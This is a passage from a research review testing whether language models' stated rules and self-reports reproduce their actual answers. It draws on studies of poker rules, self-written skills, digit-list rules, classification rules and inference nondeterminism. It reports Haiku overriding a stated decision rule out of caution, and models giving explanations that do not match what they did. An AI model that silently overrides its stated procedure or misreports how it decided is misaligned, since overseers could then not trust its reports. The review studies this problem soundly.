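Agents were much less reliable at drawing the conclusion. Wang tested this with a rule that compares two numbers. Equity is the player's chance of winning the pot, and pot odds are the amount needed to stay in, as a share of the pot once that amount is added. The rule tells the player to fold if equity is below pot odds, raise if equity exceeds pot odds by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (match the current bet). The agent had to write down its estimates of both numbers, restate the rule and give its decision. The prompt dictated the rule word for word, although Wang describes it as the agent's own stated rule.

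In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule, it should have raised because its equity was above 0.217. It called instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength".

Wang also calculated a reference move for every decision, using simulations to estimate equity. Haiku's move differed from the reference in 38% of 1,928 decisions. Of the errors he could sort by cause, 38% began with an equity estimate off by more than 0.15, and 29% were close calls. In the remaining third, 218 decisions, Haiku had reasonable numbers and the correct rule but still drew the wrong conclusion. DeepSeek-Reasoner did this in only 8% of its errors.

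All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were too cautious. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, so Haiku must be overriding the rule out of caution. That argument needs a baseline, because mistakes with no preferred direction could also look mostly cautious. Raising is the most aggressive move, so any departure from an instruction to raise is cautious, and this rule requires a raise very often. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing and pot odds are zero, so the rule is to raise with almost any hand.

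Wang's follow-up experiment is better evidence. He told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without adding remarks about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. This instruction wouldn't help a model that couldn't compare numbers, so at least half of the original misapplications were probably overrides of the rule.

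Overriding the rule can be good poker, since a sensible player wouldn't raise with every hand that passes it. Wang chose a simple rule as a fixed point of comparison and doesn't claim it is the best strategy. In a re-execution test, however, an executor that improves on the stated procedure is as much of a problem as one that gets it wrong. Telling the executor to apply the steps mechanically is an easy precaution, but it removed only half of the problem for Haiku.

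Giving an agent the rule without letting it write anything out did little to help it match the reference. In a separate set of games, Haiku matched the reference 54.6% of the time with a simpler version of the rule in its prompt and 53.1% with no guidance. Flash-Lite matched it less often with the rule (49.3%) than without it (55.9%).

### Procedures that agents write for later use

Agents that do programming or office work often use instruction documents called skills, which they load when relevant to a task. Some skills include scripts and reference files. People write many of them, but agents can also write their own. A skill written by an agent is guidance for future tasks and isn't a record of how the agent handled an earlier one. Studies of skills can therefore help show whether a model can use a procedure it wrote, but not whether its self-reports are true.

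Skills that agents write before they have tried a task seem to be of little use. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, in which skills curated by people improved agents' results but skills the agents wrote in advance helped little on average. In *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Qwen3.5-122B solved 27.7% of the spreadsheet test problems with no skill and 26.2% with one that a model had written from general knowledge.

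Ni and colleagues then had the agent attempt 200 practice problems and had further copies of the model study the records. Each copy studied one attempt and proposed edits to the skill. Those studying failures could compare the output with the correct answer. The model then merged all the edits, keeping lessons that recurred and dropping those that came from a single case. With the resulting skill, the agent solved about 40% of 200 problems it hadn't seen. On a different benchmark, which asks questions about tables from Wikipedia, its score rose from 24% to 56%.

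The gains sometimes carried over to other models. A skill that the smaller Qwen3.5-35B distilled from its failures raised the larger model's score on the Wikipedia table questions by 57.65 points, but lowered one of its scores on the full spreadsheet benchmark by 7.7 points.

Lei and colleagues ran a stricter test and got less encouraging results. Their 180 tasks form 30 families, each built around one procedure. An agent works through three learning tasks in a family and can write or revise a skill as it goes, using a summary of each attempt and feedback from an automatic checker. The skills are then fixed. In the replay phase, the agent repeats the learning tasks with these skills. In the transfer phase, it faces three new tasks per family, which hide the need for the skill in a broader request, offer a tempting shortcut, or require several skills at once.

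Ten models took part, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the main self-written condition, an agent wrote a skill after the first task in a family and revised it after later failures. Averaging the published results over the ten models, success with these skills was 4.0 percentage points higher than without skills on replay, but 2.6 points lower on the new tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 13.3 points on replay and lost 3.4 on the new tasks. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the new tasks with skills than without, by 1.1 points, or one task out of 90.

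Replay is a weak test because whoever writes the skill has already seen the checker's feedback on the same tasks. The skill can therefore contain fixes that work only on those tasks, much like GPT-4's exception for the value 6.

Writing skills before rather than after trying the tasks made little difference in this benchmark. Skills written in advance also lowered success on the new tasks by an average of 2.6 points. Agents that updated their skills after every learning task, whether or not they had failed it, scored 0.4 points higher than agents without skills, which is too little to count as an improvement.

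The most successful agents had no written procedure but could look up condensed records of their earlier attempts. They solved 37.6% of the new tasks on average, compared with about 35% for agents with no memory and 32% for agents in the main condition with self-written procedures. Lei and colleagues conclude that turning a record into a procedure throws away details the agent would have needed. When they asked for more detail by requiring agents to add a script or reference file at every update, the collections of skills grew, but success on the new tasks mostly stayed flat or fell.

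Poor writing can't be the whole explanation, however. Lei and colleagues also tested skills that a model had drafted and people had refined. When agents couldn't revise these skills, success on the new tasks fell by an average of 2.4 points. The researchers had deliberately left gaps in the skills, which may partly explain the drop, but agents may also struggle to apply a reasonable skill to a task that looks unfamiliar. The scores aren't enough to separate these causes, because no program can run a prose skill the way one ran GPT-4's list rules.

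The two studies probably disagree because their skills drew on different amounts of experience and their new tasks differed in difficulty. Ni and colleagues used 200 attempts, while the agents in *SkillEvolBench* had three attempts per family and were then tested on tasks designed to defeat a simple version of the procedure. The method of merging seems to matter less. When Ni and colleagues started from a human-written skill and learned only from failures, merging all the edits at once raised the larger model's score on the spreadsheet problems from 48.3% to 65.8%. Revising the skill after each attempt, using the same records, still raised it to 61.8%.

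## Does the stated rule reproduce the answers the model gives without it?

A model can write a good rule and apply it well even if it reached its earlier answers another way. Five studies come close to comparing the answers a model gives when applying its stated rule with those it gives without it, but each leaves out part of the comparison. Some have the model write its rule before it answers, so its answers may simply follow that rule. Others check the stated rule against the correct one without applying it.

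### GPT-4's rules for coloured shapes

Loo and colleagues came closest to the full comparison. They turned GPT-4's stated rules into Python, and the programs matched 96.3% of GPT-4's labels. The task comes from an older experiment in which people had to learn when an object counts as "wudsy", an invented word. GPT-4 saw groups of one to five objects described in text, such as "small blue rectangle". For each new group, it stated its current rule and labelled each object true or false, and the next prompt gave the correct labels under a hidden rule. There were 25 groups for each of 112 hidden rules, so GPT-4 stated 2,800 rules in all.

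In 34 of the 112 cases, the hidden rule depended only on the object's own features, as in "circle or blue". The other 78 rules were harder because they also depended on the rest of the group, as in "same colour as another object". GPT-3.5 drafted the Python code, and the researchers corrected it by hand for all the simpler cases and a random sample of 16 harder ones. On that sample, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules 95.5% of the time.

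The paper also gives a consistency figure of 89.64% for a Bayesian model, not GPT-4. This model is a program that generates many candidate rules and weighs each by how probable it is given the examples. Loo and colleagues treated the program's most probable rule as its stated rule. The figure is the percentage of the program's own labels that this rule matched in the 16 harder cases.

The Bayesian program labels an object by pooling all its candidate rules, so no single rule determines its labels. Loo and colleagues attribute mismatches between its labels and its best rule to a noise setting, though pooling can also cause them when the less probable rules together outweigh the top one. Because a system that doesn't decide by a single rule can still match its best rule on nine labels out of ten, GPT-4's 96% is weaker evidence of a single underlying rule than it looks. Chance also accounts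 for some of the agreement.

GPT-4's answers matched its stated rules much more often than those rules were right. By the last group, its rule was equivalent to the hidden one in 15 of the 34 simpler cases and in none of the 78 harder ones. To count as equivalent, a rule only had to give the correct label for every object GPT-4 had already seen, so GPT-4 could get credit for a differently worded rule, as when it wrote "triangle or rectangle" for "not circle".

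GPT-4 seems to have labelled new objects by the rule it had just written, even when examples in its prompt contradicted that rule. When the hidden rule was "same colour as another object", its final rule was "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))", which fits only 39% of the labels in its prompt. Across the harder sample, its stated rules fitted an average of 76.6% of the labels in the prompt, but its new labels followed those rules 95.5% of the time.

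The drop in GPT-4's accuracy when it had to state a rule also suggests this. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points in both the simpler cases and the harder ones (from 73.7% to 68.7% in the harder ones). Since an object has only two possible labels, at least one label in twenty must have changed. If the rules and labels had a common source, as Loo and colleagues conclude, asking for the rule shouldn't have made the labels worse.

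Loo and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4's stated rules with its direct answers, though it would have been easy. In an earlier experiment, they had GPT-4 label the same lists of objects without stating a rule. Checking the later rules against those labels would show how well the rules describe what GPT-4 does when it isn't asked to state one.

Nobody knows how people would score on this test. Piantadosi and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, asked participants to describe the rules they were using. Loo and colleagues report that the descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules the participants seemed to be applying, and that the experimenters didn't analyse them. A person can evidently sort objects by a fairly exact rule and describe only a vague one, so a similar gap wouldn't be unique to language models.

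### Rules drawn as boundaries

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, collected predictions and rules from a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They made 20 datasets of points in a plane, with labels that form patterns such as stripes, spirals and checkerboards. For each dataset, the model saw 160 labelled points and had to label 40 more. In the same reply, it had to explain its rule in words and write it as a short formula in the coordinates x0 and x1. The paper lists the predictions first. If the model kept to that order, it wrote its rule after its answers, whereas GPT-4 had written its rule before its answers.

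A formula of this kind divides the plane into regions. Suppose the model writes that a point belongs to class 1 if x0 and x1 differ by less than 0.5. A program can apply this rule to every point on a fine grid and colour each point by class. Class 1 appears as a diagonal stripe, and the stripe's edges are the rule's boundary. Garnelo and Czarnecki drew each boundary and the model's 40 predictions over the true pattern, and judged by eye what matched.

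The predictions and the explanation both matched the data in 6 of the 20 datasets. The predictions largely matched in 4 others but the explanation didn't, and neither matched in the remaining 10. Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that predictions and explanations are substantially decoupled, and warn against taking the explanations at face value.

But a rule can fail to match the data and still match the model's predictions. Suppose the true pattern is the diagonal stripe, but the model puts every point to the right of a vertical line in class 1 and reports the rule "x0 is greater than 0". Its predictions and its rule would both be wrong about the data, so the dataset would be among the 10 where neither matched. The rule would still accurately describe what the model did. Those 10 datasets are therefore no evidence for or against the reports until someone compares the rules with the predictions.

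The evidence of unfaithful reports comes from the 4 datasets with good predictions and a bad explanation. If the predictions follow the true pattern and the rule's boundary doesn't, the two must disagree somewhere, although the 40 points may not include any of those places. In the 6 datasets where everything matched, the rule and the predictions agree at least roughly. Even there, the model could have labelled the points by some other method, then looked at the data again and described the pattern it saw. The study therefore has 4 probable mismatches and 6 probable matches. An exact rate of agreement would have been easy to compute, because the formulas were already in a form a program could run, but Garnelo and Czarnecki ran them only to draw the boundaries. They report how accurate the model's predictions were on the 40 points, but not how often those predictions agreed with its own rule.

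Another experiment in the same paper suggests why the model might struggle to state its rule. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 60 labelled points from each dataset, had it label a 20-by-20 grid without asking for an explanation, and compared its labels with those of 252 standard classifiers. The best match, a method that gives nearby points similar labels, agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid. A method that copies the label of the nearest known point agreed on 91.0%. The closest matches for a second model, Qwen3-235B, were also distance-based methods.

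High agreement with a classifier doesn't prove that Claude works the same way, since good classifiers agree on easy patterns. But if Claude does decide by distance to the labelled points, it has no short formula in x0 and x1 to report. "Copy the nearest point's label" is easy to state and execute, but whoever executes it needs the whole list of labelled points. The request for a compact formula may therefore have ruled out the true answer.

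Claude's answers were harder to describe for tables with more columns. On the real datasets and two larger synthetic ones, none of the 252 classifiers agreed with more than 64.8% of Claude's predictions. Replacing some of each classifier's predictions with the most common class, and replacing more of them for tables with more columns, raised agreement by less than one percentage point. Claude therefore wasn't using a standard method with some guessing mixed in on these datasets.

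### Right answers without the right rule

In two studies from 2024, models stated their rules and gave their answers separately, so the answers couldn't follow a rule the model had just written. The models are now old, and neither study reports running the stated rules as a program.

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on rules that transform lists of digits. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The model saw five examples and had to either state the rule or give the output for a new list. The table shows how often three models got each task right.

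| Length of list | GPT-4o, rule | GPT-4o, new list | GPT-4, rule | GPT-4, new list | Claude 3.5, rule | Claude 3.5, new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 68% | 47% | 68% | 44% | 79% |
| 5 | 35% | 58% | 58% | 63% | 22% | 65% |
| 8 | 33% | 42% | 46% | 42% | 24% | 46% |

The models answered new cases correctly more often than they stated the rule correctly, except for GPT-4 on lists of eight. When Li and colleagues added examples one at a time, a model nearly always answered a fixed test question correctly before it first stated the rule correctly. The researchers conclude that the models' answers rarely depend on a rule the models have worked out.

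These comparisons require the rule to be right for every list, but the answer to be right for only one. Suppose the true rule adds the first number to the second, but the model follows and states a rule that doubles the second number. On the list [4, 4, 1], both rules give [4, 8, 1], so the model's answer is marked correct and its rule incorrect, even though it followed the rule it stated. Such coincidences are probably too rare among random digits to explain Claude 3.5's 43-point gap on lists of five, but running the stated rules would have shown how much of it they explain.

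In an experiment closer to re-execution, Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to write down its rule and apply it to the new list. Its accuracy on the list questions was 56%, compared with 76% when it answered directly. The share of correct rules was 46% either way. Execution errors are unlikely to explain the drop, because the calculations were easy and most of the models did this sort of arithmetic almost perfectly in pilot tests. If GPT-4o had been using its stated rule all along, being told to use it shouldn't have lowered its accuracy by 20 points.

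However, the loss depended on how the researchers posed the questions. It was 15 points when they presented the same rules as real-life problems, such as trading goods, but only 4 or 5 points when the rules appeared as Python functions or applied to strings of letters. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, without telling it to apply a stated rule, also lowered its score on the lists to 57%. So part of the loss may come from writing before answering, whatever the model writes.

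Li and colleagues think the models rely on examples that resemble the question. To test this, they varied how close the examples were to the list in the question. With lists of five numbers, GPT-4o got 84% right when every number in every example was within 1 of the number in the same position in the question, 66% with random examples, and 49% when no number was that close. After it had answered one question correctly, it could get more than 90% of very similar lists right, but its accuracy fell as the lists became less similar, to as low as about 50% over the full range.

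Models also did worse when the examples and the question were in different formats, such as lists and a trading problem, even though the same rule applied to both. Someone who had worked out the rule could apply it in either format. The result is consistent with copying from similar examples, although the models could also have failed to notice that the same rule applied.

### Rules a model follows but can't state

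*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reports results that are harder to explain by resemblance. The models in the study labelled short strings of words by simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The researchers checked that a model's answers followed the rule before asking the model to state it. The check included strings altered to catch a model that was using a slightly different rule, for example with the key word misspelled, its capitals changed or a synonym in its place.

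This check mostly resolves the problem with the tabular study, because if a model's answers follow the true rule almost perfectly, a statement that matches the true rule also matches the model's answers. Sherburn and colleagues also accepted a stated rule that differed from the true one if it described the model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs.

For the three rules it followed best, GPT-4 labelled all the ordinary strings and 93% of the altered ones correctly. It stated the rule correctly 72% of the time and always picked it out from two options. The original GPT-3 labelled the strings almost as well, at 99% and 90%, but stated its rules correctly only 7% of the time.

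Sherburn and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on labelled strings until, for each of ten rules, it labelled more than 90% correctly on both ordinary and altered strings. In 200 attempts it never stated the correct rule. After further training on correct explanations of the other rules, it still never stated the correct rule for seven of the ten.

Part of this failure may have little to do with self-knowledge, because training only on true-or-false labels could leave a model bad at writing explanations of any kind. Choosing between two written options avoids that problem, and the trained GPT-3 did better than chance on this test for only six of the ten rules. So for some rules it could recognise a description that it couldn't produce.

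GPT-3 may also have followed the rules less closely than its scores suggest, because the altered strings in the main test were of types it had seen in training. Sherburn and colleagues also tried leaving one type out of the training and then testing on it. GPT-3 stayed above 90% for all ten rules when the unfamiliar strings contained a planted instruction, for six rules when they had extra spaces, and for only three when they had Markdown formatting. If a change in formatting stops a model from applying "contains the word 'lizard'", the model isn't quite using that rule, and we can hardly expect it to report it.

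The researchers did most of this work before June 2023, and GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 shows that models were quickly getting better at stating such rules. Even a correct statement wouldn't be evidence of privileged access, since someone else could infer the rule from the same examples.

### Training a model to state the rule first

In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a much closer link between rules and answers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that handles images and text, on questions that make sense only with the examples provided. In one set, the model has to work out an arithmetic operation from the examples and apply it. The trained model writes out the rule behind the examples, then uses it to answer.

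The researchers first trained the small model on examples of good reasoning. To make these, they replaced the images with detailed captions and had a language model reason its way to a rule and an answer. They kept its reasoning only if the answer was correct and a second language model judged that the rule matched the true one. They then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers and the required format, but not for the rule.

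The trained model averaged 93.1% on the arithmetic questions, compared with 74.8% for the original model answering directly. On the clock questions, the average rose from 43.6% to 76.0%. Li, Jiang and colleagues report that stating the correct rule leads to stronger and more stable performance. Some of the gain probably comes from reasoning in general, because another 3-billion-parameter model trained to reason, but not to state rules, scored 79.4% on arithmetic and 64.8% on clocks.

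These results are consistent with the older ones. GPT-4o stated the right rule for fewer than half of the lists in *MIRAGE*, so making it apply its stated rule was bound to spoil some answers it would otherwise have got right. Similarly, GPT-4 did better without a rule on the small grids in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. A model that usually finds the right rule risks far fewer correct answers by applying it.

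The multimodal study also doesn't show that stated rules describe the answers a model gives without writing a rule first. The researchers discarded every training example in which the rule or the answer was wrong, so the training itself linked the two. The trained model writes its rule before answering, as GPT-4 did with the coloured shapes. To test whether the rule also describes its direct answers, someone would have to make the model answer immediately and compare those answers with the rule's output.

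### No rule, or a rule without words?

When a stated rule fails to reproduce a model's direct answers, the model may have used no rule, or it may have used one that it couldn't put into words. The second explanation is hard to refute until a researcher proposes a specific rule to test, because any set of answers fits some rule if the rule is complicated enough.

The fine-tuned GPT-3 is the strongest evidence that a model can follow a rule it can't put into words. The researchers knew the candidate rule in advance, GPT-3's answers followed it on thousands of possible strings, and the model couldn't state it. GPT-3's trouble with unfamiliar formatting weakens this evidence, because it suggests that the model had learned a rough substitute for several of the rules.

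The evidence suggests that GPT-4o wasn't using any short rule for the digit lists or the points in the plane. If it had worked out how the digits change, it should have done about as well on lists unlike its examples as on similar ones, but it did far worse on the unlike ones. This isn't conclusive, because a model with a roughly correct rule would also do best near the examples the rule was fitted to. But a model with such a rule could have reported it, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 20 points when it applied the rules it reported.

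The two explanations also overlap. Copying the nearest example is a procedure, and a model that answered this way could report that accurately. Most of these experiments make such a reply unlikely, because the prompt states that a rule exists and requests it. Loo and colleagues told GPT-4 to learn "the secret rule" and to begin its reply with the words "Based on your examples, I've learned that...". A model that had only compared each object with earlier ones would have to invent a rule to follow these instructions.

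A fairer test would let the model report that it judged by similarity to particular examples, and would then execute that report like any other. The executor would need those examples as well as the stated procedure. Test questions far from every example would help distinguish a model that copies the answers to the most similar examples from one that applies a general rule, since the two should answer such questions differently.

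## How much agreement would chance and random variation produce?

An agreement rate such as the 96.3% between GPT-4's labels and its stated rules is hard to interpret on its own. A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, which limits how closely any rule can match it, and two methods with nothing in common can still agree on most inputs.

### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The server converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them, which is called sampling. A setting known as temperature, T, controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. If token i has score y_i, its probability is

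p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

Suppose the letting agent's model chooses between "approve" and "refuse", and at a temperature of 1 it approves with probability 0.8, making approval four times as likely as refusal. Halving the temperature squares that ratio to 16 to 1, so the probability of approval rises to 0.94. Doubling the temperature cuts the ratio to 2 to 1 and the probability to 0.67. At a temperature of zero the formula no longer works, and the server takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer.

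A language model's output often varies between runs even when its settings are meant to make it repeatable. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

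The paper also gives a much larger gap of about 70 points, but that gap is between two ways of scoring the same ten runs, not between two runs. The first counts a question as right if any run got it right, and the second only if every run did. On college maths, Mixtral-8x7B scored 75% the first way and 3% the second.

GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about whether a route returns to its start, but on only 50% of college maths questions. Requiring all ten runs to match is a strict standard, though. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, any two runs will agree about 90% of the time, but all ten will give that answer only about 60% of the time.

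### Why the same prompt gets different scores

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

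In the post, Horace He argues that parallel calculations on a graphics chip, which finish in an unpredictable order, are not the main reason the order varied. Many engineers had thought they were. When he multiplied the same two matrices repeatedly on such a chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

He attributes most of the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the programs that do the arithmetic split sums differently depending on the batch's size. A prompt can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. The server would produce the same scores again if it received exactly the same requests from everyone, but no single user controls what the others send.

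The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, but once one token changes, everything after it can change too. He asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

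He then replaced the arithmetic programs with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new programs were slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test with a smaller model to do a job that normally took 26.

Engineers have since reduced this slowdown. SGLang and vLLM are open-source software for running models on servers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with He's 62%, and adds a seed that makes random choices repeatable at higher temperatures. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, describes a similar mode, still in beta. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that one request needing this mode forces the whole batch through the slower programs, and proposes checking the fast output and rolling back where the check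 fails. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the slowdown as negligible for its own batch-invariant text generation, and *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports generation times only 4% to 17% longer than normal.

Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, store a model's parameters in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which makes the rounding errors smaller.

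### How repeatable are current models?

Researchers can use these fixes when they run a model themselves, but with many commercial models they can't even set the temperature to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected that setting in the experiments for *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), and Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature setting, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026).

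*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) has the most useful figures for current models. Each model received a requirement, such as a minimum number of meters in a study, and documents about a blood glucose meter. It had to label the requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine, and quote the passages it relied on. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times a day on two days, using the most repeatable settings each service accepted. The table shows the first day's results from each developer's own service.

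| Model | Prompts with a changed label (of 70) | Prompts with changed evidence (of 70) | Average chance that two runs give the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 11 | 96.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 | 91.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 42 | 90.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 89.7% |

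The variation is uneven across prompts, which the averages don't show. GPT-6 Astra gave the same label on every run for 64 of the 70 prompts, but on the other six, two runs disagreed about half the time. A re-execution test with many prompts like those six would show a lot of disagreement even if the model's report were true.

Suzuki also found that turning reasoning down to the lowest setting increased the number of changed labels in seven of the eight cases where the service allowed it. For GPT-6 Luna, it rose from 14 to 42. Researchers who want direct answers without written reasoning therefore can't rely on a repeatability figure measured with reasoning on.

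A model's answers can also vary with the day and the service. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of each day, but for one or two prompts the label changed between the first day and the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed some part of its output on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service and on only two through Amazon's. An experimenter who collects the direct answers and the executed answers in different weeks, or through different services, may mistake such changes for a fault in the model's report of its procedure. Alternating the two kinds of request is safer.

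Suzuki works for a company that built a deterministic system for these assessments, and the prompts all come from one specialised field, so the exact rates may not carry over to other tasks. But one experiment isolates the cause well. Gemma 4 31B gave identical outputs to every repeated prompt when batch invariance was on, but when it was off on the same server, the output varied on 58 prompts and the label on five.

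A model's repeatability needs to be measured separately from its accuracy. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that each small model's score barely changed across ten repetitions of a test, but models with nearly equal accuracy differed greatly in how consistently they answered individual questions.

### The repeatability baseline

Suppose the model approves a particular applicant with probability 0.8 and refuses her with probability 0.2. Two independent direct answers are both approvals with probability 0.64 and both refusals with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. In general, two independent answers agree with probability Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers.

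An executor can exceed this baseline, matching the model's direct answer more often than a second direct answer would. For this applicant, a fixed rule that always approves will match 80% of the time. A fixed rule can exceed the baseline whenever the model gives more than one answer and doesn't give them all equally often. If p is the probability of an answer, p² is at most p times the largest probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most the largest probability.

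Raw agreement can be higher for a false report than for an accurate one. If a model weighs an applicant's job history in a way that leads it to approve her 80% of the time, and it describes that process accurately, an executor that follows the description with the same variation will match the direct answer 68% of the time. This is lower than the 80% match from a made-up rule that always approves her.

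Running both the direct question and the stated procedure several times solves much of this problem. If the direct answers split 80 to 20, following an accurate account of the process should produce roughly the same split, while following the made-up rule gives 100 to 0. An experimenter who only wants to know whether a rule predicts the model's usual answer can take the majority answer from nine direct runs, which in this example will be the usual one about 98% of the time.

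To estimate the baseline, the experimenter can submit each input several times and count the pairs of runs that agree. If eight of ten runs end in approval and two in refusal, 29 of the 45 pairs agree, or 64%. This is close to the true value of 68% for a model that approves that input 80% of the time.

The probabilities in Σp² must come from repeated answers to the same input. A model that approves 80% of all applicants might give each applicant the same verdict every time, which would make its repeatability 100%. Applying the formula to its overall approval rate would wrongly give 68%.

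Exact repetition can also make a model look more stable than it is. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the share of runs that produced a distinct output. For GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of zero, the share was 0.24 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.57 when the researchers changed it. These figures count any difference in wording, so they overstate how often the answers changed. But on a batch-invariant server, exact repeats would not show this sensitivity at all, because even when two answers are almost equally likely, the model gives the same one each time until someone rephrases the question. Since the instruction to execute a procedure changes the prompt, harmless rewordings provide a fairer baseline than exact repeats.

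### Correcting for chance

The repeatability baseline doesn't account for agreement by chance between unrelated methods. Suppose the model and the executor each refuse 90% of applicants, independently of each other. They will both refuse 81% of applicants and both approve 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

If they actually agree on 85%, the rule has achieved very little. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, expresses this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

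κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the model and the executor had each approved half of the applicants, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Small samples make the problem worse. With 100 applicants, the margin of error on an agreement rate of 85% is about seven points either way, so the result is compatible with no relationship. Reliably distinguishing 85% from 82% takes more than 500 applicants. Choosing a more balanced set of applicants is usually easier.

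By this measure, GPT-4's stated rules and its labels for coloured shapes agree well above chance. Even if the rules and the labels had both given "false" 90% of the time, 96.3% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.79. But GPT-4 may simply have been following the rule it had just written.

Kappa doesn't correct for agreement that arises because two good methods are both right. If two methods are each wrong on 5% of inputs, they are both right on at least 90%, so they must agree at least that often. If their errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, they agree 90.5% of the time. If the correct answers are also split evenly between yes and no, kappa is 0.81, even though the methods may work in completely different ways.

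The model's mistakes are more informative than its correct answers. A model with 95% accuracy will get about 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. An unrelated method with the same accuracy and independent errors would share only two or three of those mistakes. A true account of the model's procedure should reproduce most of them, except those caused by execution errors or noise. Real methods often fail on the same hard questions, so the fairest comparison is with another plausible rule of similar accuracy.

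### Is the report itself stable?

A model's report of its procedure can vary between runs, as its answers can. In Suzuki's experiment, the evidence models cited changed more often than their labels in most cases. For some models, the cited evidence differed on as many as 30 prompts where the label was the same in all five runs. These citations are part of the original answer rather than a later account of the model's steps, and a model could have relied on several passages and quoted only some. Still, someone who read only one run could not have known that the next might cite different evidence.

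Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that many faithfulness tests overlook this kind of variation. The tests compare a model's outputs before and after a change to the input. Researchers who use them assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar. But a missing comma can change a model's output, and the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure sensitivity to the prompt separately. Their opinion paper draws on other people's experiments, and its argument is strongest against tests that use a single run. If a model contradicts itself on 5% of inputs and its stated rule fails on 30%, the variation alone doesn't explain the failures.

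*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* tested whether an irrelevant suggestion can change what a model reports about itself. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. Each model rated its own strain from 1 to 7 with every action. It could also use a tool described as resetting its processing to a baseline. The tool did nothing except return a message confirming the reset.

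None of the models completed the task, but their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after they used the tool. In separate runs, a tool that only checked the system's status produced smaller drops, from zero for Claude to 0.57 for Grok. The description mattered more than the confirmation message, since the average drop was still 1.29 points when the message was neutral.

The models chose when to use the tools, which complicates the comparison. The reset tool's description included advice to use it when strain was high, and high ratings tend to fall afterwards anyway. The neutral tool's description had no such advice, so the neutral tool doesn't fully control for that fall. The ratings over whole sessions are better evidence. Claude's average rating rose by 0.65 points from early to late in the sessions with the reset tool and by 1.60 in those with the neutral one, although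 there were only ten sessions of each kind per model.

In another version, the researcher told the models to treat such language as cosmetic and rate only their progress on the task. Gemini and Grok still gave lower ratings after they used the tool. Claude stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result.

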